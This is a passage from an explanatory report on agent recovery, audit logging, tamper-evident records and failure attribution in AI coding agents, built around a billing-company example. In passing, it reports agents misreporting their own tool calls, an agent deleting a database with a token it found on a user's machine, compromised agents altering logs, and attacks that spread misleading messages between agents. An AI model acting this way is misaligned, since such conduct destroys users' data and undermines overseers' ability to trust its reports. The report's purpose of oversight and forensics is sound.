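Operators sometimes need to restore the agent itself, for example when it crashes three hours into a task. Many agent frameworks save snapshots for this purpose. (Programmers also call these checkpoints, but they are unrelated to the checkpoint review at the handoff.) Wu and colleagues show that restoring an agent from a perfect copy of a snapshot can still put it in a situation that never existed.

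Suppose the billing agent starts at 10:00 with a file that contains a fault. It corrects the file at 10:10, and the tests pass at 10:20. Then something fails, and the operator restores the files from 10:00 but leaves the agent's conversation as it was. The faulty file is back, but the conversation still contains a note that the tests passed. Both are genuine, but they never existed together in the original run. The agent may now release the faulty file without rerunning the tests.

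More generally, after an agent is restored, its saved parts are as they were at the snapshot, its unsaved parts may be in any state, and the outside world is still in the present. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this combination can fail. The table gives the share of test runs in which they found each one. The examples are based on theirs.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
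| The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs | A crash resets a file to its original template, but a record that the file passed a check survives | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | A test result from after a repair returns with the file from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the snapshot | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
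| The agent repeats a step with a different result | A random selection of tests caught a defect the first time and misses it the second time | 67.7% |
| The restored agent has no record of an effect outside the system | The agent requests a second access key, while the first stays active and nobody tracks it | 2.3% |

The researchers tested five frameworks on 347 tasks each, for a total of 1,735 runs. LangGraph and CrewAI save the progress of a workflow, Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves a complete isolated computer, including its running programs. For each run, the researchers picked a snapshot at random, restored it with the framework's own mechanism and repeated the later steps where necessary. AI agents did most of the analysis, and a manual check confirmed 98.7% of the failures they reported.

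The frameworks fail in different ways. E2B never left out internal state or mixed parts from different moments, because it saves the entire contents of its computer at once. Only Hermes and Cline mixed parts from different moments, in about 70% of their runs. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, while Hermes restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Even with E2B, half of the runs produced a different result when the agent repeated its steps.

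These percentages measure risk, because they include any mismatch that could change a task's outcome. An agent might notice many of these mismatches or finish the job correctly anyway. The 2.3% for forgotten outside effects is low mainly because most of the tasks involved local files and databases. An agent that sends invoices has many more chances to forget such effects.

One simple part of the remedy is to save specific details in the snapshot, such as the date and the invoice numbers. The researchers found 1,357 places where an agent's saved state relied instead on a phrase such as "now" or "current state". If the billing agent has a pending instruction to send today's credit notes and an operator restores the agent the next morning, "today" means a different day.

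### Preparing the undo before the action

An agent can also prepare for failure before it acts, by recording how to reverse or offset what it is about to do. This practice is well established in databases but still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, permissions or unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 (6%) include any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information.

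The 27 works cover three different abilities: restoring an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system. Ding and colleagues don't count the last one separately but say it is rarer still. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census, and they counted mostly research papers. Commercial products may offer more, as Replit and Railway do for databases.

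In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, an early example of a runtime (the software in which an agent's actions run) designed to let people undo those actions. They argued that people can often judge an action more easily once they see its result, so the runtime should let them undo it afterwards and limit the possible damage in case it can't be undone.

Later designs borrow the saga from database engineering. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Chang and Geng that applies sagas to several agents working together and uses separate agents to check the results. In a 2026 design by Chen and colleagues, the system groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction and tracks their effects, so that it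 can cleanly abandon a partly completed task. Both designs need someone to have defined a compensating action that works. Such an action is easy to define for a wrong ledger entry, but may not exist for an email containing confidential figures.

An agent's record can also be wrong if the agent crashes between acting and recording the action. If the billing agent sends a credit note before recording it, a crash between the two steps leaves the note unrecorded, and the agent may send another. If it records the note first and crashes before sending it, the customer never gets one. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources such as accounts, and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem.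 The tests placed each failure at the worst possible moment, so these numbers don't predict how often agents will duplicate payments in practice.

A better protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The billing company could build the key from the invoice number and the reason for the credit. It should not let the agent invent the key, because a restored agent may word its request slightly differently the second time, and the service would treat it as new. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, address this problem and recommend recording the original result and reusing it rather than sending the request again. Idempotency keys work only if the receiving service supports them, and many services do not.

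Two proposals make rollback part of a larger control system. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) saves the affected state before a destructive action so that the system can restore it. Its main result, that it blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, measures prevention rather than recovery. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback among six ways to intervene in an agent's work, such as pausing it or asking a person. Tallam tested the component that makes the decisions, but not the whole system with a live agent.

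Ding and colleagues found no work in their collection that reports how often recovery succeeded after stored state had become corrupt, or what it cost. They also found no benchmark for cases where the agent's permission has expired by the time someone wants to reverse what it did. For example, the billing agent might have had access to the payment service on the 4th but lost it by the 31st.

Until such figures exist, a company can run its own trial. The billing company could have its agent issue credit notes in a test system, interrupt it after it sends a note but before it records it, restore the agent, and count the duplicate and missing notes. If 100 interruptions produce neither, the company can say with 95% confidence that recovery fails in fewer than about 3% of cases like those it tested.

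## What must be recorded to know which agent did what?

To undo the rounding change, the billing company's engineers had to find everything it had affected, including two files, four weeks of invoices and possibly a note in the agent's memory. They could do that quickly only if someone had kept a record while the agent worked. Some of the evidence exists only briefly, such as the text in the model's context when it decided what to edit.

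### The fields of a record

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists what investigators need to know after an attack on an agent, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. Most of the list also applies when an agent makes an honest mistake. The table applies the list to the rounding change and adds the approver, the merge and the deployment, which matter for code. The entries are invented.

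| Field | Entry for the rounding change | What it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and identity | Billing agent, using its own account | Whose permissions did it use? |
| Model and settings | Model version B, standing instructions version 12 | Which other changes came from the same version? |
| Request | Ticket from an employee: round the tax on each invoice line | Did the agent misread the request or do as asked? |
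| Context read | The ticket, two invoice files and their tests | What could the agent have known? |
| Memory | Wrote a note that the company rounds line by line | What else needs correcting after a revert? |
| Tool calls | Edited two files, ran the invoice tests (all passed), opened a PR | What did it actually do? |
| Approver | Name, time and the exact version approved | Who accepted the work, and did it change afterwards? |
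| Resulting change | The merge on the 3rd, with its identifier | What should engineers fix or revert? |
| Deployment | Live from 19:40 on the 3rd | Which invoices are affected? |

On the 31st, the engineers use the deployment time to identify which invoices to recalculate, and the memory entry to find the note to correct before the agent edits the file again. They use the model version to find the 400 changes for a triggered audit. The context entry shows that the agent never opened the closing program, though the engineers need more than one entry to work out what caused a failure.

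For several fields, Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to show both what could have happened and what did. For example, the billing agent may have had permission to merge its own work, even though a person approved this change. The company needs a record of the permission to tell how many other changes could have skipped review, and a record of the approval because it might otherwise wrongly conclude that this one did.

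The log should also show which account an agent used, because an agent can act under its own account or a person's. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database with an access token it had found on the user's machine. Recording which token was used for each call would reveal this, but the log should hold only an identifier for the token, since anyone who reads a working token can use it.

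Pustozerova and colleagues call their list preliminary and leave open which fields should be compulsory. They have not tested whether investigators do better with all of these fields than with half of them.

### Labels on code today

Researchers who study public projects have far less information. AIDev's labels rely on three kinds of marker. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the names of their branches (separate lines of work within a project), as in "codex/". Devin and Copilot open PRs from their own bot accounts. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to the PR description. Developers often put the same kind of line, called a trailer, at the end of a commit message.

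These markers usually identify a product but seldom a model version. Some are also easy to lose or fake. Git, the tool most projects use to store their history, does not reliably keep the name of the branch a commit came from, and it accepts whatever author name is in the local settings.

An agent's commits can be hard to identify even when its PRs are marked. Codex marks its PRs, but its commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of them carry any marker. They therefore excluded Codex when they measured who wrote the commits. For the other four agents, an average of 78.8% of the commits in a merged agent PR were counted as the agent's, and only 54.1% of the PRs contained only agent commits. The true shares are probably higher, because every unmarked commit from an ordinary account was counted as human.

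A label can also overstate an agent's contribution. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues checked a random sample of 325 merged PRs attributed to agents in AIDev. One researcher read each PR's commits and judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring trivial ones such as added spaces.

| Who made the substantive changes | Share of the 325 PRs |
|---|---|
| The agent alone | 67.1% |
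| The agent and a person | 21.8% |
| A person alone | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 4.9% |

The label is right for 88.9% of these PRs if it is taken to mean that the agent did at least some of the work, and for about two-thirds if it means the agent did all of it. Among the PRs that the researchers went on to follow, Devin had made substantive changes in 98.4% of its checked PRs, compared with 82.8% for the other four agents combined. This difference makes sense because Devin usually works with less direction from developers.

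A second rater independently labelled 100 of the PRs, and the two raters agreed closely. But both relied on the same commit history, so they could both mislabel a Codex commit that carries only a developer's name.

The audit also started from PRs that already had an agent label, so it can't show how many agent PRs are unlabeled. Unlabeled agent PRs end up in the human comparison group and make the two groups look more alike than they are. A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving each agent its own account and having the software that runs the agent record the model version. It would still need to record when an employee edits the agent's work before the merge.

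### What the agent did and why it says it did it

A list of tool calls shows what an agent did, but it may not show why. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that investigates why programs can't connect to a database. In one run, it checks the listener, the program that accepts connections, because it is working through every layer in order. In another, it checks the listener because it recognised a code in the error message. The tool calls are identical in both runs.

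Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, propose that agents record their reasons in fixed fields at every step. In their example, the agent records that it intends to find out which node (one of a group of linked servers) has failed. The tool's output shows that the third node has no listener. The agent then records its observation, that the missing listener explains the failed connections, and its inference, that it should change its plan and investigate that node. Because every run uses the same fields, a company can find out how often its agents change their plans after the first step, without reading thousands of transcripts.

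The agent supplies all of these reasons itself and may invent an explanation after the fact. The proposal therefore includes three interceptors, programs that record the agent's activity without its help. One sits between the agent and its tools, another logs the commands the agent runs, and the third watches for changes to files. The agent can read their logs but not alter them.

After each session, another program compares the agent's account with the intercepted calls. It looks for calls the agent left out, calls it reported but never made, and calls whose details differ, then gives the account a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent in their own deployment that reported searching the Montreal region when it had searched Ashburn. At the billing company, the same comparison would expose an agent that claimed to have run every test when it had run only those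 for invoices.

The score doesn't measure whether the agent's reasons are true. An agent could report every call correctly and still give a false motive for each one. The interceptors as described also leave gaps in the logs. If the agent runs a script that sends data over the network, the logs show the command that started the script but not necessarily the data it sent.

The paper has an evaluation plan but no results. Vispute and Kadam intend to measure fidelity scores across many investigations and have experts rate the agent's stated intent in 50 randomly chosen steps. They compare self-reported reasons to a doctor's case notes, which are useful even though the doctor writes them. The comparison is partly fair, but hospitals have long experience of judging when to trust case notes. Until someone publishes comparable evidence about when to trust agents' reasons, an investigator should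 treat the intercepted calls as evidence of what happened and the agent's reasons as leads to check.

### What investigators recovered from one agent

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what traces a real agent leaves when nobody has prepared for an investigation. They studied OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can send emails, control a browser and run commands. They installed it on a virtual machine, had it perform one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action.

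Conversation transcripts were the best source. They contain the messages between user and agent, any change of model during the session, and each tool call with its inputs, result and time. If the agent had read or edited a file with its own tools, the investigators could often recover the earlier contents. They could also trace scheduled tasks and work that the main agent had passed to helper agents. An investigator has to read the helpers' transcripts carefully, because they label the main agent's instructions as messages from a "user".

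The biggest gap was the context, the single text that OpenClaw assembles for the model from instructions, memories and files but does not store. Investigators can estimate it from the surviving files, but a user may have edited those files directly, which leaves no entry in the transcript. The list of tools available to the model is also hard to recover, because it appears in separate runtime logs and OpenClaw deletes any older than 24 hours the next time it starts.

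Losing those logs also removes a check against tampering. If a tool call appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. Had the billing agent run on OpenClaw, the engineers could still have found its edits of the 3rd in the transcript on the 31st, but the runtime logs would probably have been gone for weeks.

The agent's reasoning was only partly visible. OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider sends, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries, sometimes with an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the clues that had shaped their answers, so even the complete reasoning text might mislead.

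An agent's actions must be recorded during the original session, because an investigator who reruns the task may see a plausible but different sequence of actions. Given the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of recurring duties.

The study covers only evidence on disk, from one version of one agent on one operating system. Other agents may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. Investigators in that study recovered no structured record of tool calls, but they had not set out to find one, and AutoGen's developers had been phasing out its runtime logging.

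### Making changes to a record visible

Even a complete record is of little use if someone can alter it undetected. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) lists the lack of signed action logs and tamper-evident audit trails among the gaps in current AI governance.

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes but makes them detectable. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the function that calculates fingerprints, then:

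hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Suppose the log of the rounding change has 40 entries, and someone edits entry 12 to claim that the agent had read the closing program. The entry will no longer match its stored fingerprint. The editor can hide this by recalculating that fingerprint and the 28 after it, which a computer does in an instant. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that neither the agent nor its operators can change. The final fingerprint of an edited log will then differ from the copy. Entries made since the last copy remain unprotected.

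A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text. For instance, the billing company's build system could sign a statement, called an attestation, that it built the version deployed on the 3rd from a particular commit. This would link the deployment entry to the merge.

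Khan and colleagues propose cryptographic logs of human decisions on high-impact actions, including whether the person approved, changed or refused the action. Such a log would prove that the rounding change was approved with the reviewer's key, but not that the reviewer read it. If the agent runs on an employee's computer and can access the employee's key, the log may not even prove that a person was involved.

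A signature also doesn't show that a statement is true. If the agent writes that it ran every test and signs the entry, the company has reliable proof that the agent made the claim, but not that the tests ran. Neither a signature nor a hash chain can reveal an action that nobody logged. To find those actions, the company needs a second source, such as the interceptors that Vispute and Kadam propose.

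### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that edits billing software would probably fall outside these rules. The table shows the four main duties. Providers develop an AI system or have it developed, and deployers use it in their work.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
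|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must log events throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers must do the same, and must immediately report serious incidents to the provider and then the authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

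The earlier of the two dates applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, and the later one applies to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that both dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

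The date for Article 73 comes from Pustozerova and colleagues. On their reading, the duty to report incidents began more than a year before the duty to keep the logs that would explain them. It is unclear how much the reporting duty means in the interim, because it covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules for those systems don't apply yet. The duty also depends on actual harm, so a hijacked agent or a latent defect that has hurt nobody would not trigger it.

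Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the law do not prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory changes or the chain of people and agents who passed on a task. A provider could therefore keep logs for the required time and still be unable to fill in half of the table for the rounding change.

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the faults described earlier, the slowest of which took about five months to surface. But suppose that on 3 January an agent changes a calculation used only in the year-end accounts. The fault would appear on 31 December, almost six months after the company could have deleted the log. Such delays may be common for minor problems, since many of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were still in the code after nine months.

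Six months is only the minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same wording for providers. For a system that runs a task once a year, that period is arguably more than a year. The billing company could keep the short entries, such as the model version, approver and merge, for as long as the code is in use, and delete the bulky tool outputs sooner.

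### The privacy objection

A more complete record reveals more about people who never agreed to appear in it. OpenClaw's files included the names, account numbers, photos and voice messages of people who had written to the agent on Telegram. When a user deleted a conversation, OpenClaw renamed the transcript but left it on the disk. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act let that law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

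One option is to record where information came from instead of copying it. Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number for outside data, and ask for a full copy only where no versions exist or the agent can change the data. The billing company could log an invoice number and leave the customer's name and address in the invoice system. This works only while that system keeps the version the agent saw.

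Another reply is to separate what a company stores from what it discloses. Engineers may need a full transcript to find a fault, while a public report needs only broad categories. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident on purpose, hoping the victim's mandatory report will reveal trade secrets. A report limited to categories would reveal less to such an attacker, though a rare combination of categories could still identify the company.

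Deletion is harder to combine with a tamper-evident log. If a customer asks the company to erase their data and the company removes an entry from a hash chain, the chain fails verification. The usual solution is to store the personal text elsewhere and put only a fingerprint in the chain, calculated from the text and a random number. The company can later delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain. Without the random number, someone could recover a phone number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible phone number.

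With these measures, the record of the rounding change would need very little customer data. An agent that answers customers' emails is a more difficult case, because its work consists of personal messages. If the company deletes the messages after a month, it can still prove that the agent sent a reply on the 3rd, but not what the reply said.

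## How is a later incident traced to the agent that caused it?

A record of the rounding change helps only once someone knows to look at it. When the month-end close fails on the 31st, the billing company's engineers have to search about 2,000 changes merged since the last successful close. They have to trace the failure to the change that caused it, then to the agent that wrote the change, and sometimes to a single step in that agent's work.

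### From the failure to the change

The usual method is bisection. Engineers start with a version they know worked, such as the one from the last close, and the current version, which fails, then test the version halfway between. If it works, the faulty change came later, and if it fails, the faulty change is the midpoint or an earlier one. They repeat this on the remaining changes until only one is left. Each test halves the number of remaining changes, so eleven tests are enough for 2,000 changes (2¹¹ is 2,048). At 20 minutes a test, that takes under four hours, compared with almost 28 days to test every change in turn.

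The engineers should test each version of the code by having it issue the same sample invoices into an empty copy of the ledger, then running the closing program on those invoices. If they restore the old code and rerun the close on the live ledger, it will still fail, because that ledger already contains the wrong totals. Some of the sample invoices need several lines, since both ways of rounding give the same tax on a one-line invoice.

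Bisection works best when a faulty version fails every time. If it fails in only one run out of five, a single run will wrongly clear it 80% of the time, and one such mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. To keep the overall risk of a wrong turn below 5%, engineers need about 25 runs of each version tested, or 275 runs instead of 11. They may be unable to reproduce a failure like Microsoft's at all, because it needed an unusual load on a depleted set of servers.

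Bisection also assumes that one change alone caused the failure. If two changes caused it together, bisection finds only the later one. In CrowdStrike's case, it would have led engineers to the July update, but not to the older code, already on customers' machines, that couldn't handle the update.

If engineers know which line of code is wrong, they can use line blame, a version control feature that shows the last change to each line. This takes seconds, but the last change to a line may not be the one that made it wrong.

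To trace thousands of faults, researchers use an automated method called the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. The program starts from a change that fixed a bug and lists the lines that the fix removed or altered. It then runs line blame on the version just before the fix to find the changes that last modified those lines, and discards any made after someone reported the bug. The remaining changes are the suspected causes of the bug. The table shows how this method can go wrong.

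| What happened | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has edited the line since | An agent renamed a variable in the rounding code on the 12th | The renaming becomes the suspect |
| The fix only adds lines | Engineers add a missing check for blank fields, the kind Google's code lacked | There is no old line to trace |
| The fix is in different code | Engineers make the closing program round each line too | The last change to the closing program becomes the suspect |
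| The fix includes unrelated edits | An engineer also tidies up a date format | The change that wrote the date format becomes a suspect |

Later versions of SZZ skip edits to comments and formatting, which rules out some changes that didn't cause the fault. But when the fix is in different code from the fault, running blame on the fixed lines can't find the change that caused it.

### From the change to the agent and the step

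Once the engineers have found the change from the 3rd, its provenance record should show which agent and model version made it. If one agent did all the work, they may need nothing more. But suppose a team of agents made the change. A planner told a searcher to look only at invoice code, an editor changed the rounding, and a tester ran only the invoice tests. The engineers then have to decide which agent's instructions to change.

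Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

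One of the methods in that work imitates bisection by asking a language model which half of the log contains the error, then halving again. Engineers who bisect code can run a test at each midpoint, but this method relies on the model's guess. Its accuracy depends heavily on the model used. When Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran it for *CoLFA*, it found 7.1% of the decisive steps with one model and 28.3% with another.

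In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead reran each failed task and looked for actions that were more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Engineers have long used similar comparisons to find faults in ordinary programs. One standard formula scores each action by dividing the number of failed runs that contain it by √(F × A), where F is the total number of failed runs and A is the number of runs, failed or successful, that contain the action.

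Suppose the billing agents repeat the rounding task ten times, and six results break the close. The planner limits the search to invoice code in all six failed runs and in one good run, which gives a score of 6/√(6 × 7) = 0.93. The tester runs the invoice tests in all ten runs, which gives a score of 6/√(6 × 10) = 0.77. The planner's instruction is therefore the more likely cause. Ge and colleagues designed their own formula, which also allows for some agents being more active than others, and used it to find 29.35% of the decisive steps.

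The best results of 2026 are much higher. Luo and colleagues trace handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and names, back through the log from the final result, so the model reads mainly the steps connected to the failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. An investigator who traced only where the answer came from might blame the program.

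The table compares these methods on the Who&When logs. The 126 short logs average 8.7 steps, and the 58 long ones average 51.6. Luo and colleagues ran the simple method in the top row for comparison. The overall figures for Guo and colleagues combine their results for the short and long logs.

| Method | Right agent, all logs | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right step, all logs |
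|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole log, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 39.7% | 3.4% | 28.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 52.4% | 32.8% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 54.8% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, Jev | 64.1% | 54.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |

The last two rows have equal scores, but Guo and colleagues' result is more impressive because only Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task. Two other papers from 2026, *ReCast* and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also report the best step accuracy on this data in their own comparisons, so there is no agreed best method.

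The best methods in the table miss the decisive step in more than half of the logs, and in about two-thirds of the long ones. Luo and colleagues also tested 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. Their better result was 23.6% accuracy for the exact step and 36.2% for a step within five places of it. An engineer could use such a result to decide where to start reading the log, but not to settle who was at fault.

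Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, partly because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 3.6 agents in the short logs and 5.7 in the long ones. In its tests on the long logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but found the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. The agent's name may be enough to choose which changes to check in a triggered audit, but engineers usually need to know the step to correct the agent's instructions.

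Scores on other collections can be much higher. Guo and colleagues found 80.9% of the decisive steps in runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft multi-agent system, where other researchers had planted the errors, but only 31.0% in the long Who&When logs, which come from the same system and contain natural errors. The natural logs may be harder because of their length, but planted errors may also be easier to spot. Guo and colleagues first had to remove data that revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% on another collection, which isn't comparable either. A method can also benefit from patterns in where the marked steps fall, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares scores with guesses based on position alone.

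All the Who&When logs come from tasks that failed. The billing agents' log from the 3rd ends with passing tests and an approved change, and the failure came four weeks later in another program. To use any of these methods, the engineers would first have to add what happened on the 31st to the log. The benchmark scores don't show how well the methods would then work.

### When there is no single cause

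These scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) questioned this with a new collection of 289 logs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases.

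The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of the right approach. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might find it reasonable to start by writing code. In the rounding case, one engineer might blame the planner for limiting the search, another the tester for skipping the closing program, and a third the employee who wrote the ticket. All three can be right, and each explanation would lead to a different repair.

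In and colleagues found that models asked several times suggested a range of causes, many of which matched the experts' reasons. They conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks are mostly due to the benchmarks rather than the models. This is partly convincing, since a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some sensible answers wrong. But it's also easier to match one of several accepted answers than a single one. Engineers may find the ranking most useful, which lists first the steps that all three experts marked.

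When investigators can't name a cause, it helps to work out why, because the remedies differ.

| Problem | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The record is missing | The agent's software deleted its runtime logs after a day | Keep better records next time |
| The step is hard to identify | The log is complete, but the mistake is one of 156 steps | Search the log and test the most likely steps |
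| The cause is diffuse | Several agents' actions together produced the failure | Change how the agents' work fits together |

Suppose the closing program allowed a gap of up to 100 euros, and changes by three different agents each added 40 euros. The total gap is 120 euros, so the close fails, but removing any one of the changes would let it pass. Bisection would find only the last one. If a fourth agent adds 40 euros, the gap is 160 euros, and removing any one change still leaves 120. Engineers who removed the changes one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

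Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, designed a method for errors that appear only in the exchange between agents. They first ask a model whether a certain kind of error occurred anywhere in the full log, and then which agent or agents were responsible.

The cause may also lie outside the agents. Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, and found that many apparent failures of the model began in the system around it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they prepared for the Australian government, that when agents from several organisations work together, a failure can come from interactions that no single organisation can control.

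### Replaying the run with one step changed

Investigators can use counterfactual replay to check an expert's opinion about whether a step mattered. They restart the recorded run at that step, have the agent choose again, and let the run continue. If the result is usually different, the step probably mattered.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that the answer depends on how the rest of the run continues. Mahale built a small artificial example with four steps, each of which chooses 0 or 1. Step B retrieves a fact, and step D acts on it, copying B's value 90% of the time and choosing the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of B and D, so steps A and C don't affect it. For a run in which B and D both chose 1, giving an outcome of 1, the table shows how much the outcome changes on average when one step chooses again.

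| Step | Role | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps keep their original randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | Retrieves the fact | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| C | No effect | −0.05 | 0 |
| D | Acts on the fact | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Restarting the run at step A makes step B choose again too, so A appears to matter as much as B even though it has no effect. To avoid this, investigators can replay the later steps with the same random numbers as in the original run. Steps A and C then correctly show no effect.

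However, a step can influence the outcome and still have a measured effect of zero. In about one run in ten, D does the opposite of B. If investigators keep D's randomness fixed in one of these runs and switch B from 1 to 0, D switches from 0 to 1. The average stays at one half because B's direct effect and its effect through D cancel out.

The result is also zero when an agent always makes the same choice. The ticket asked for rounding on each line, so the billing agent would probably make the same edit in every replay, and the replays would show no effect for the edit that broke the close. Investigators would have to force a different edit to measure the original edit's effect.

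They also need to decide what they mean by a cause. Mahale compared two reasonable rules on 60 runs of the artificial example. Under the first, the cause is the last step that still affects the outcome, which is where the outcome became fixed. This was D in every run. Under the second, the cause is the step whose own choice made the largest difference, which was B in 52 runs.

Replay can help when the cause is spread across steps, if investigators change several at once. Mahale builds on work by Shah that uses the Shapley value, which divides an outcome among contributors by averaging what each adds across all the orders in which they could join. In the example with four changes of 40 euros, each change would receive a quarter of the blame. The number of combinations grows from 16 for four changes to more than a million for 20, so investigators usually have to test a sample.

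Mahale published a plan for a test on a live system but no result, because no suitable system was available. A real replay would need the original randomness, which the agent's operator may not have recorded. It would also need test copies of outside services, so that replaying a run doesn't send the company's invoices again.

### Linking the records of several agents

Investigators can avoid some of this guesswork if the records already show which agent used what. Liu, Gai and colleagues tested this in *Agent-Canary-Mas* (October 2026). Their system tests how a misleading message from one agent affects a long task that several agents share, and is unrelated to canary releases despite its name.

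The researchers built 975 pairs of tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. Both tasks in a pair have the same goal, agents and tools, but in one a participant supplies something misleading. For example, a service might claim in a directory that it can approve payments. A coordinating agent chooses that service, and another agent may then mark a batch of payments as ready. Each agent's log could look normal because the agent received a valid message and acted on it.

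The attack on the first agent often succeeded in 90% or more of cases, but the share of successful attacks that then caused real harm varied from 7.1% to 100%. An alarm at the first agent therefore does not reliably indicate whether harm will follow.

The researchers then tried two ways of identifying the responsible agent. With only the ordinary logs of the communication protocols, they scored 29.7% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The score rose to 95.5% when they also linked the records of which agent was chosen, what it delivered, who used it and what changed as a result.

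This is strong evidence for linking records, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers planted one responsible participant in each harmful task, trusted all the logs, and excluded cases in which agents worked together to cause harm. The score is probably a poor guide to tracing incidents whose causes are spread across several participants.

The billing company could use the same idea without a team of agents. If each invoice included the version of the software that issued it, and the closing program recorded which invoices it had read, the engineers could trace the gap in the totals directly to the version deployed on the 3rd and might not need bisection.

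### Attribution at Amazon and Hugging Face

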